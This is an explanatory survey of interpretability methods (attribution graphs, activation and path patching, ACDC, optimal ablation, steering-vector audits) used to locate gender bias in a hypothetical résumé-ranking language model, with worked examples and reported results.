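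If the feature is 5 units above its average, and each further unit would lower the loss by 0.02, the score is −(−0.02) × 5 = 0.10. Without the feature, the completion would be about 10% less likely.

Both completions follow the same prompt, so the prompt's activations are identical and only the gradients differ. Subtracting one completion's scores from the other's removes features that make any sensible reply more likely and leaves those that favour one completion over the other. In the ranking model, the two completions would be "Yes" and "No". The difference between their log-probabilities is the logit difference $m$, so the procedure attributes $m$ to features, using the average activation as the substitute.

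The gradient measures how much a feature could raise the probability of the completion if it became stronger. Attribution multiplies the gradient by how far the feature actually was from its average, so the two can rank features differently. Suppose that one more unit of a feature for sarcasm would lower the loss by 0.05, but the feature is at its average strength on this résumé. Its attribution is 0. One more unit of a feature for employment gaps would lower the loss by only 0.01, but the feature is 8 units above its average, so its attribution is 0.08. Somebody who wants to steer the model towards this answer should try sarcasm first, but an auditor who wants to know why the model gave the answer should look at employment gaps. Dupre la Tour and Mossing similarly recommend using completions that the model itself produced, because text written by somebody else may not reflect anything the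 model would do.

The same feature, which they associate with provocative and extreme language, came first in both case studies. They then tested the selected features by steering, and many changed the behaviour.

The procedure has several limitations. It uses the plain first-order estimate, so it can miss a feature on a plateau. It scores only the prompt's tokens, so it misses anything that first arises while the model is writing the completion. It also compares each feature with its average, so if fine-tuning has raised a feature equally on every prompt and the auditor computes the average on the fine-tuned model, the difference is zero. Above all, the auditor needs examples of the behaviour to build the pairs, and she won't have any if she has never seen the behaviour.

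### Information flow routes

In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) trace a prediction without gradients or a second prompt. They treat the forward pass as a graph. Each token has a node for its residual stream after every attention block and after every MLP block. The edges are the operations that connect these nodes: attention from the same or an earlier token, an MLP block, or the residual stream carrying a vector forward unchanged.

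The search begins at the last token's stream after the final layer. It scores every edge that enters this node, keeps those above a threshold $\tau$, moves to the nodes where they start, and repeats the process until it reaches the input. Each node is a sum of incoming vectors, $y = z_1 + \dots + z_n$, and the importance of an edge depends on how close its vector is to the sum:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\big), \qquad \text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

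Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. The importances at a node add up to 1, so with $\tau = 0.04$ the search can keep at most 24 edges per node.

The search requires only one forward pass. On 50 examples of the task with two named people, it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated method based on patching. The routes included most of the heads that earlier researchers had found by patching.

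Ferrando and Voita also argue that patching depends too much on the choice of the second prompt. In their example, the model reads that an event lasted from, say, 1745 to 17__ and has to fill in a later year. Earlier work compared this with a prompt whose starting year ended in 01. The same heads were important for that prompt too, since the model still needs a larger number. When Ferrando and Voita used 00 instead, those heads became less important. An auditor who compares "Adam" with "Anna" has the same problem, because her result may depend on those two names.

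But the importance formula has a serious weakness for auditing. For example, the vectors $z_1 = (4, 1)$, $z_2 = (1, 1)$ and $z_3 = (-2, -1)$ add up to $y = (3, 1)$.

| Vector | Distance from $y$ | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 = (4, 1)$ | 1 | 3 | 0.6 |
| $z_2 = (1, 1)$ | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| $z_3 = (-2, -1)$ | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Without $z_3$, the sum would be (5, 2), so $z_3$ changes the result a lot. Its importance is still zero because it points away from the sum. The search could therefore miss a head in the ranking model that reduced an applicant's score by cancelling part of what other heads had written.

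The formula measures what went into the last state, regardless of which token the model predicts. That includes whatever makes the model answer in English or choose between "Yes" and "No" at all. On the task with two names, some general-purpose heads appeared in nearly every route. They disappeared only when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for a contrasting prompt, so an auditor who wants to isolate one influence still has to choose a comparison.

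### Attribution graphs

An auditor cannot tell from a route through an MLP block what the block computed. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) breaks these blocks down into features. The paper comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Each of its attribution graphs traces one output token on one prompt.

They first train a transcoder. An SAE rewrites an activation, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input by way of a long list of features, few of which are active at once. It can therefore stand in for the block's computation. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

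$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoders had 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 10 million for a small 18-layer research model.

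The researchers build a replacement model by substituting these predictions for all the MLP outputs. The research model's replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts, all of which the original got right with less than 80% confidence. This is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so they build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at each layer and position. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights that heads give to different positions) and the rescaling denominators at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on that prompt.

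Because of the freezing, only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers lie between one feature and the next. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's strength and $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of the target's input with respect to it. This is again gradient times change in activation, with a baseline of zero, but here it is exact, because the relationship is linear. A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input. The threshold can still mislead a reader of the graph. If a feature needs an input of 1.0 to become active and two sources supply 0.6 each, the graph shows two equal contributions, although removing either source would switch the feature off completely.

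Besides active features, the graph has nodes for the input tokens, the output logits and the transcoder's errors. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one has to stop there.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. With $N$ for the matrix of scaled edges, the total influence of every node on every other, over all paths, is

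$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

For example, if a "female given name" feature supplies 30% of the input to an "employment gap" feature, which supplies 20% of the input to the logit of "No", that path contributes 6% of the logit's input. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. People then label the remaining nodes, which can number in the hundreds, and group similar ones by hand.

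The original model might reach the same activations by a different mechanism, so the researchers treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. One test used the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph shows one set of paths for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum, which combine to give 95. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. Its estimate of the size stayed about the same, but the last digit changed to 8, which is what it would get by adding 9 to itself. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

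They also compared one feature's influence on another in the graphs with the effect of ablating the first feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the pairs. The tests of individual mechanisms were coarser. The researchers usually changed several features at once, kept the attention patterns fixed, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

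Making each graph takes little computing once a transcoder exists, but training the transcoder takes a lot. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes about 210 hours on an H100, a processor used for AI training, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced free software for making the graphs. Researchers had already used the software on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

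### What the graphs leave unexplained

On one prompt in the research model, 61% of the influence on the output came from the input tokens by way of features, and the other 39% began at error nodes. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit when features supply some of a node's input, was 80%. Pruning also lowers the score. On another prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 87%, while the default pruning left a graph with 55 nodes that scored 70%.

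These figures come from ordinary text, and they can be much worse for unusual prompts, which auditors often try on purpose. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware, written with scrambled capital letters, that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its source.

The graphs also omit inactive features. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for well-known people. To explain why the model makes up an answer, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph doesn't contain them. In the ranking model, a "strong leadership" feature might be active on Adam's résumé and inactive on Anna's. It would be missing from Anna's graph, even if its inactivity explained her lower score. The auditor could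 find it by comparing her graph with Adam's.

A more basic problem is that the local replacement model matches the original only when neither is changed. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew from layer to layer. The cross-layer design may contribute to this because it merges the original's successive steps. On one prompt, features for Copenhagen and Denmark appeared to reinforce each other over several layers with a separate transcoder for each layer, but the cross-layer graph did not show this.

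Freezing attention causes the largest gap. A graph shows what a head moved from one position to another, but not why the head attended to that position. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", its graph shows that the model copied the letter from option B, but not how it chose that option. Ameisen and colleagues say that this makes their graphs essentially useless for many prompts. A graph of the ranking model could have the same problem. If the applicant's sex determined whether a head attended to her management experience or to her career break, the graph would show the career break lowering the score, but not the role of her sex.

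### Explaining where a head attends

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. Before the softmax, the score that a head gives to position $k$ from position $q$ is $x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix belonging to the head. If an SAE rewrites both residual streams as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

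$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k \;\approx\; \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j$$

Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the strength and direction of a feature at position $q$, and $a_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at position $k$. The full version adds terms for the bias and the SAE's error. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend there.

They applied this to the question of whether a banana is yellow. The older kind of graph showed that features at the word "banana" led to the answer, but these features were similar whether the question said "yellow" or "red". Different heads carried them in each case. One group attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another when it didn't. When the researchers changed only the input to these heads, weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Heads in the ranking model could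 compare a first name with a job title in the same way, and an auditor could see this only if her trace explained attention.

There are far too many possible paths through attention heads between two features many layers apart, so Kamath and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and traced one layer at a time. As a result, their edges pass through the real MLP blocks, which are not linear, and the first-order estimate is again only an approximation. The edges also explain a head's scores but not how those scores compete in the softmax, which divides a fixed amount of attention among all positions. A head may therefore attend to one word mainly because the others scored low. For the multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to options with an active "correct answer" feature, but they could not work out how that feature arises because of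 error nodes.

Other researchers replace the attention block, much as a transcoder replaces an MLP block. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) trains a substitute called Lorsa, which has many more heads than the original block but uses few of them at each token. A team at Fudan University has added these heads to attribution graphs as nodes. According to *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, published by Neuronpedia, the site's users can make such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and see which pairs of features made a head attend to a position. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead look for the small sets of directions in which two positions must match for a head to connect them (*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*).

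Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives GPT-2 extra training that removes most of its attention connections. To cover 90% of the attribution, graphs of the changed model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than graphs of the original. These graphs are much easier to read, but they describe the changed model, so an auditor would have to show that the company's own model works the same way.

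### Tracing through a long answer

An attribution graph starts from a single token. If the ranking model writes 500 tokens of reasoning before answering "No", a trace from "No" may lead to the word "gap" in that reasoning, and the auditor then has to ask why the model wrote "gap".

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this with a graph whose nodes are tokens. Any attribution method can supply the edges, which show how strongly each generated token depends on the prompt and on the tokens generated before it. The weights entering a token add up to 1. Suppose "No" depends on the applicant's name with a weight of 0.1 and on the word "gap" with a weight of 0.5, and "gap" depends on the name with a weight of 0.4. The name's influence on "No" along these two paths is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, three times the direct weight. *Tracing the Evidence*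 (2026) describes a related method, FlashTrace, which starts from a whole passage of output and follows the influence back through intermediate tokens for a limited number of steps. Both methods identify the words that mattered, and the auditor can then look for components or features at those positions.

Work on features has so far divided long answers into pieces. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate graph for each step of the reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens and produces a compact graph for each sentence. Both approaches give the auditor many more nodes to interpret. An answer with 20 steps and 55 nodes per graph would have 1,100. *ADAG* (2026) automates this work for graphs of Llama 3.1 8B. It traces back from the five most likely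 next tokens, groups the nodes, and has a language model summarise what activates each group and what the group contributes to. The auditor reads far less, but she has to check the summaries as well as the trace.

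## Choosing only targets that pass a replacement test

The strictest way to choose a target is to replace an activation and accept it as a target only if the output changes as the auditor's hypothesis predicts. A probe shows what the activation contains, and an attribution score estimates how much replacing it would change the output without testing it.

The argument for this approach is that a network uses an activation only if its output depends on that activation. Mueller and colleagues use the philosopher David Lewis's definition of dependence. Part of that definition always concerns a situation that did not occur, so a record of normal activations cannot establish dependence. Suppose two ranking models have identical layers up to layer 35. In the first model, the later layers ignore the gender direction, and in the second, they lower the score for "Yes" in proportion to it. Every probe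 at layer 35 gives the same result for both models, but changing the activation along that direction affects the output only in the second. The measured effect of such a change is also the standard for judging attribution scores.

### One patch in the sentence about John and Mary

The standard test case is a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes such sentences. The main metric, the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely.

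Activation patching needs a corrupted prompt as well as this clean one, and it can detect only the components that handle whatever differs between the two.

| Corrupted prompt | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | John, named first | The recipient's name and position |
| Mary and John … Mary | John, named second | The name only |
| Mary and John … John | Mary, named first | The position only |
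| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | Both names, and the repetition of one |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends using prompts that differ only slightly when searching for components, and a wide range of prompts when confirming a finished circuit. Patching between two prompts will miss any component that treats them alike, such as one that makes the model answer with a name rather than another kind of word.

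Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used pairs that differ only in position. They replaced the residual stream at the last token after layer 8 with the one from the sentence in which the names come in the opposite order. They measured the fraction of the logit difference that the patch removed:

$$1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after the patch}}{\text{logit difference before the patch}}$$

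The average fall was 124%, which takes a sentence that starts at 3.5 down to about −0.8, so the model ranks "John" above "Mary". The wrong name came out ahead in 55% of the patched runs, although the right answer to both prompts is "Mary". At this point, the last position contains a signal about which of the two names to skip. The signal is to skip the first name in "John and Mary … John" and the second in "Mary and John … John". Patching the second signal into the first sentence makes the model skip "Mary".

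When they replaced the activations of the layer 8 MLP block instead, the fraction was −8%. The patch slightly helped the model, so the MLP block fails the test that the residual stream passes.

### Sufficient or necessary

Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching a corrupted activation into the clean run (noising) tests whether the clean activation was necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

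A component C with two inputs, A and B, illustrates why. We use 1 for an input's value on the clean prompt and 0 for its value on the corrupted one. If C is an OR gate, it is active when at least one input is 1, whereas an AND gate is active only when both are 1.

| | Insert corrupted A into the clean run | Restore clean A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| OR gate | 0 or 1 gives 1: no change | 1 or 0 gives 1: behaviour returns |
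| AND gate | 0 and 1 gives 0: behaviour breaks | 1 and 0 gives 0: no change |

Suppose two heads in the ranking model both copy information about sex to the last position, and either is enough to lower the score. If the auditor corrupts them one at a time, she will find neither. Suppose instead that a neuron lowers the score only when the résumé has both a woman's name and a gap in employment. If the auditor restores these inputs one at a time, she will miss both.

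Restoring can also miss components that the model needs. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, because its clean value already reflects the earlier steps. Restoring the head alone does nothing, since "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting finds the head, the neuron and both words. An activation can therefore pass the sufficiency test without the auditor learning how the information got there.

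In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran both tests on every connection in GPT-2 small. They classed a connection as part of an AND gate if only corrupting found it, as part of an OR gate if only restoring found it, and as additive if both did. In the sentences with two names, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, and the AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. Removing one connection from an OR gate changed the output very little. Circuits from the combined search also varied less between random seeds, and removing them from the model did more damage. But they reproduced the model's behaviour no better than circuits from corrupting alone, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better. An auditor who uses both tests is less likely to overlook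 one of two redundant parts.

### Patching a single path

An auditor may find that A and B both matter without knowing whether A affects the output through B, or affects it directly while B strengthens or cancels A's signal. Path patching, which changes a value only along chosen connections, can distinguish these cases.

Wang and colleagues introduced the method to trace the two-name task back from the logits. For each head, they replaced its output with the one it produced on a sentence with three unrelated names, and let this change reach the logits through the residual stream and the MLP blocks but not through other heads. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 greatly reduced the logit difference. These "name mover" heads attend to the recipient's name and copy it to the output. Patching two other heads raised the logit difference, so those heads normally reduce the model's preference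 for the right answer.

Wang and colleagues next looked for what controls the name movers by patching the paths from every earlier head to the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. They found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that direct the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Another round of patching identified heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads, and it retained 87% of the logit difference when they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages.

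*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the technique into a general way to state claims about where a behaviour is located. According to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), this version handles any number of paths.

### ACDC, an automated search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes many such rounds. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC:

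1. Draw the network as a graph of components and connections, and record every activation on the corrupted prompts.
2. Start at the output and work back towards the input. At each component, take the incoming connections one at a time.
3. Replace what the connection carries with its corrupted value, keep all earlier removals in place, and run the model on the clean prompts.
4. If the predictions move away from the original model's by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise, put it back.

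With $G$ for the full model, $H$ for the graph so far and $e$ for the connection, the condition for removal is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\Vert\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\Vert\, H) < \tau$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit.

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections in this graph. On the task of completing a date range with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of them, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

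Testing each connection takes one forward pass for every prompt in the dataset, so a model with about 32,000 connections needs about that many passes for a single pair of prompts. Llama 3 70B has about 13 million connections if every component connects to every later one. At one second per pass, the search would take 155 days for one pair of résumés. An auditor would first have to narrow down the connections to test, for example with the gradient-based scores from edge attribution patching.

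ACDC is also greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a removal. If two connections form an OR gate, where either one is enough, ACDC removes the one it tests first because the other still works, and then keeps the other. The testing order therefore determines which connection the auditor sees. Conmy and colleagues report one case where the order affected their results.

### What to put in the component's place

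The replacement value can change which component ranks as most important. Suppose one head in the ranking model adds 5 to the logit difference on every résumé, while another adds 1 for men and subtracts 1 for women. Replacing a head's output with zero (zero ablation) changes the logit difference by 5 for the first head and by 1 for the second. Replacing it with the head's average output over equal numbers of men and women doesn't change the logit difference for the first head but still changes it by 1 for the second. An auditor looking for the effect of sex needs the second head, but zero ablation ranks it below the first.

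Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, and suggest that later parts of the network may rely on a component's average activation as a constant. They instead replaced activations with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names, computed separately for each sentence template. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar intact. Conmy and colleagues prefer to substitute activations from another input, because averages, like zeros, can put the network in an unrealistic state.

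However, replacing activations with zeros sometimes works better than replacing them with real activations. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers whose correct circuits they knew, because a compiler had built the weights from a written program. ACDC performed poorly with activations from corrupted inputs, but with zeros it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero.

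In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson explain these disagreements by separating two effects of a replacement. It deletes the information the component carried about the input, and the researcher wants to measure the effect of that deletion. But it may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. The ninth head's output from Adam's résumé could make later layers treat Anna as a man, and a value that conflicts with the rest of the run could produce nonsense. Either would overstate how much the head's information matters.

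To reduce spoofing, they choose the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the original model's prediction on input $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is its prediction when component $A$ has the fixed value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. Li and Janson find $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from $A$'s average value. Because $a^*$ is constant, replacing $A$ with it deletes all the information $A$ carried about the input. They prove that no input-independent replacement can cause a smaller average loss. Any extra loss from replacing $A$ with zeros, its average value or its value on a randomly chosen input must therefore come from spoofing.

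Researchers ranked the attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small by importance on the two-name task under several replacements. They compared each ranking with the one from matched prompts, in which only the names differ.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with matched prompts | Share of the measured loss that remains with the optimal constant (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.59 | 11% |
| Average | 0.83 | 33% |
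| Random other input | 0.83 | 18% |
| Optimal constant | 0.91 | 100% |

For the median component, zero ablation produced about nine times as much loss as the optimal constant. The rank correlation between zero ablation and matched prompts was only 0.59, so an auditor who examined the top ten components under one method could easily study different components from an auditor who used the other.

The optimal constant doesn't require matched prompts, which are hard to construct for many tasks. Matched prompts usually have to share nearly all their tokens, and a résumé that mentions a women's hockey team may have no natural counterpart of the same length. But a constant removes all the information a component carries, so the auditor cannot use it to attribute a head's effect to sex in particular.

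### Later layers that compensate

Replacement tests may understate a head's importance, because other heads can take over when the auditor replaces it. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Only some of the backup heads that took over had behaved much like name movers before the knockout.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same phenomenon in factual recall. After researchers knock out one attention layer, another increases its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it on a million tokens of ordinary training text, rather than on a single task, and found it in models of different sizes and families, particularly in their later layers.

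This self-repair can distort a ranking as well as hide a component. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, it typically compensates for about 70% of the lost effect. If one head contributes 1.0 to the logit of "No" and a backup restores 0.7, the patch shows an effect of 0.3. A head that contributes 0.4 and has no backup would then rank higher.

Heimersheim and Nanda reply that repair is incomplete, so an important head can usually still be detected. The auditor can also measure a head's direct effect by path patching, which keeps other heads from reacting. If she suspects that two heads can replace each other, she can patch them together or use the restoring test, which finds both inputs of an OR gate.

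These remedies work best when the auditor already knows which heads to group. Wang and colleagues checked their circuit by removing the same sets of heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the results. The results differed little when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst sets found some for which the results differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads with different functions, so the researchers would not have thought to test them.

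*The Hydra Effect* also asks whether the component responsible for an output is the one that acted in the intact network or the ones that would have replaced it. For the auditor, the answer depends on the purpose of the audit. The head that acted explains a past rejection, but if the company wants to stop the model from using sex as a factor, it also has to address the backup components.

### Patching a direction that the model does not use

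To isolate sex from whatever else a head's output carries, the auditor can patch along a single direction $v$ and leave the rest of the activation alone:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{Anna}} + (p_{\text{Adam}} - p_{\text{Anna}})\,v$$

where $v$ has length 1 and each $p$ is the strength of that direction in the corresponding activation. One method, distributed alignment search, finds $v$ by gradient descent, adjusting it until the patch changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. Makelov and colleagues show that a direction can pass this test even though the model does not normally use it.

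The simplest example is a network with one input $x$, three hidden units and an output equal to $x$. The hidden units are $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and the output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. Unit $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit $h_2$ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero.

Now patch from $x = 3$ into $x = 1$ along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally.

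| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run with $x = 1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run with $x = 3$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| $x = 1$ after the patch | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The output changes from 1 to 3, as it would if the patch had replaced the input, but $h_3$ has not changed. The patch activated the dormant unit based on a difference in the disconnected unit.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues searched the MLP block in layer 8 for a direction that carries the position of the names. Patching along the direction they found removed 47% of the logit difference, although patching the entire block removed none. MLP blocks are prone to this because they have many more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. In GPT-2 small, the MLP's output matrix maps at least 2,304 of the 3,072 neuron dimensions to zero.

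This also suggests a check, in which the auditor removes the part of $v$ that the next matrix ignores and patches again. For the direction in the MLP block, the effect fell from 47% to 14%. In a similar check, the effect of a direction in the residual stream after the same layer fell only from 141% to 128%. Makelov and colleagues think the model really uses the residual-stream direction. They ask for evidence beyond a patch's effect on the output, but they do not reject patching along directions. They also suggest that dormant pathways explain why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that does not store it.

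The word "illusion" is debatable. In the three-unit network, rotating the coordinates makes the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the signal, and makes one of the other two disconnected and the other dormant. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in that example. Another possible interpretation is that the MLP block contains two directions that both carry the variable and normally cancel out. They consider this unlikely in real models, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP block between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. In a real model, a rotation would also have to mix the activations of separate components. Their argument therefore depends partly on a judgement about which descriptions of a network are natural. It is less controversial that an auditor should not yet report that the model uses a direction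 if that direction has a large effect and its whole component has none.

### Sensitivity auditing with steering vectors

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) builds an audit around a replacement of this kind. The method first extracts a direction for a concept. For gender, it uses sentences written to reflect gender stereotypes and weights each one by how strongly the model associates it with women or men. Cyberey, Ji and Evans choose a layer and a scale for the direction on a separate set of sentences.

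The audit uses different texts, such as the profiles of 1,000 loan applicants with gender given as "unknown". For each profile, it changes the activation $h$ at the chosen layer to

$$h' = (h - \rho\,\hat{v}) + \lambda v$$

where $v$ is the scaled direction, $\hat{v}$ is the same direction with length 1, and $\rho$ is the strength of the gender signal already in the activation, relative to neutral text. The subtraction removes whatever signal the profile contains. The second term adds a chosen amount, from masculine at $\lambda = -1$ to feminine at $\lambda = 1$ in steps of 0.2. The auditor fits a straight line to the model's answers across these eleven values. Its slope measures how sensitive the model is to gender, and the model meets the requirement if the slope is close enough to zero. At one second per pass, 1,000 profiles would take about three hours, because the auditor does not have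 to search through components.

Cyberey and colleagues simulated decisions on criminal sentences, credit, university admissions and medical diagnosis. In the credit task, they compared the slopes with two tests from outside the model: stating the applicant's gender, and adding a first name that is almost exclusively male or female. The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of a "bad credit" rating. A negative number means women receive better ratings.

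| Model | Steering, two versions of the direction | Stated gender | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.1, −4.8 | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | −2.4, −0.9 | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.2, −1.8 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | −3.7, −2.2 | +1.1 | −1.8 |

An auditor who tested Llama 3.1 8B only by stating the applicant's gender would have found almost no bias. The names are the best evidence that steering detected something real. A steered activation does not come from an actual applicant, so its effect could in principle run through a dormant pathway, but ordinary names moved the ratings in the same direction in all four models. The close match for Llama depends on extreme names, and the difference fell to 1.3 points when the comparison included all names that were more than 90% male or female. The sizes are also not strictly comparable, because a slope is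 the change per unit of $\lambda$ and the other figures are differences between groups.

Both kinds of test found little bias in most models on admissions and diagnosis, so steering does not produce large scores on every task. Steering also interfered less with the rest of the profile than adding names did. Cyberey and colleagues measured the share of variation in the ratings that came from other variables, such as credit history. On a scale from 0 to 1, steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07.

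The results for race are harder to interpret. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, had to decide whether to convict a defendant based on one quoted statement. It convicted 2.9 points more often when the statement was in African American Language than when an equivalent statement was in mainstream English. Steering towards the concept "black" gave a slope of 19.7 points with a direction from one layer and 4.6 with a direction from another. The conviction rate was 14.7 points lower when the prompt described the speaker as black than when it described the speaker as white. Cyberey and colleagues take such reversals as a sign that testing only inputs and outputs is unreliable. But the model may also respond differently to a stated race than to a way of speaking, in which case one slope cannot describe both.

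The audit also does not show which words in a profile activate the direction, or which components carry its effect to the answer. In the ranking model, a steep slope would give the auditor good reason to examine the gender direction at that layer, but she would need path patching or a trace to find out how a real résumé leads to a lower score.

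## Choosing targets without tracing

A probe needs a labelled variable, a trace needs an output to explain, and a replacement test needs a hypothesis. Suppose the company only asks whether anything is wrong with its ranking model. The auditor has no suspicious rejection to trace back from, and she may never think to probe for the actual problem. She can still choose targets by a rule. For example, she might examine layer 50 at the last token of every prompt, the features that changed most during fine-tuning, or any activation that a general-purpose tool can describe in words.

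This is the main argument for choosing without tracing, but there are two smaller ones. A fixed rule takes no time to apply, whereas a search over layers or components can take days. A fixed rule also prevents the auditor from trying many layers and reporting only the one with the most striking result. The risk is that she ends up examining a part of the network that has nothing to do with the problem.

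### Which layer and which token

Auditors who settle on one layer usually choose one in the middle of the network or somewhat later. Dupre la Tour and Mossing took their features from a middle layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a residual stream that holds little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer and the prediction of the next token at the last. Anything the ranking model works out about an applicant should therefore be easiest to find in the layers between.

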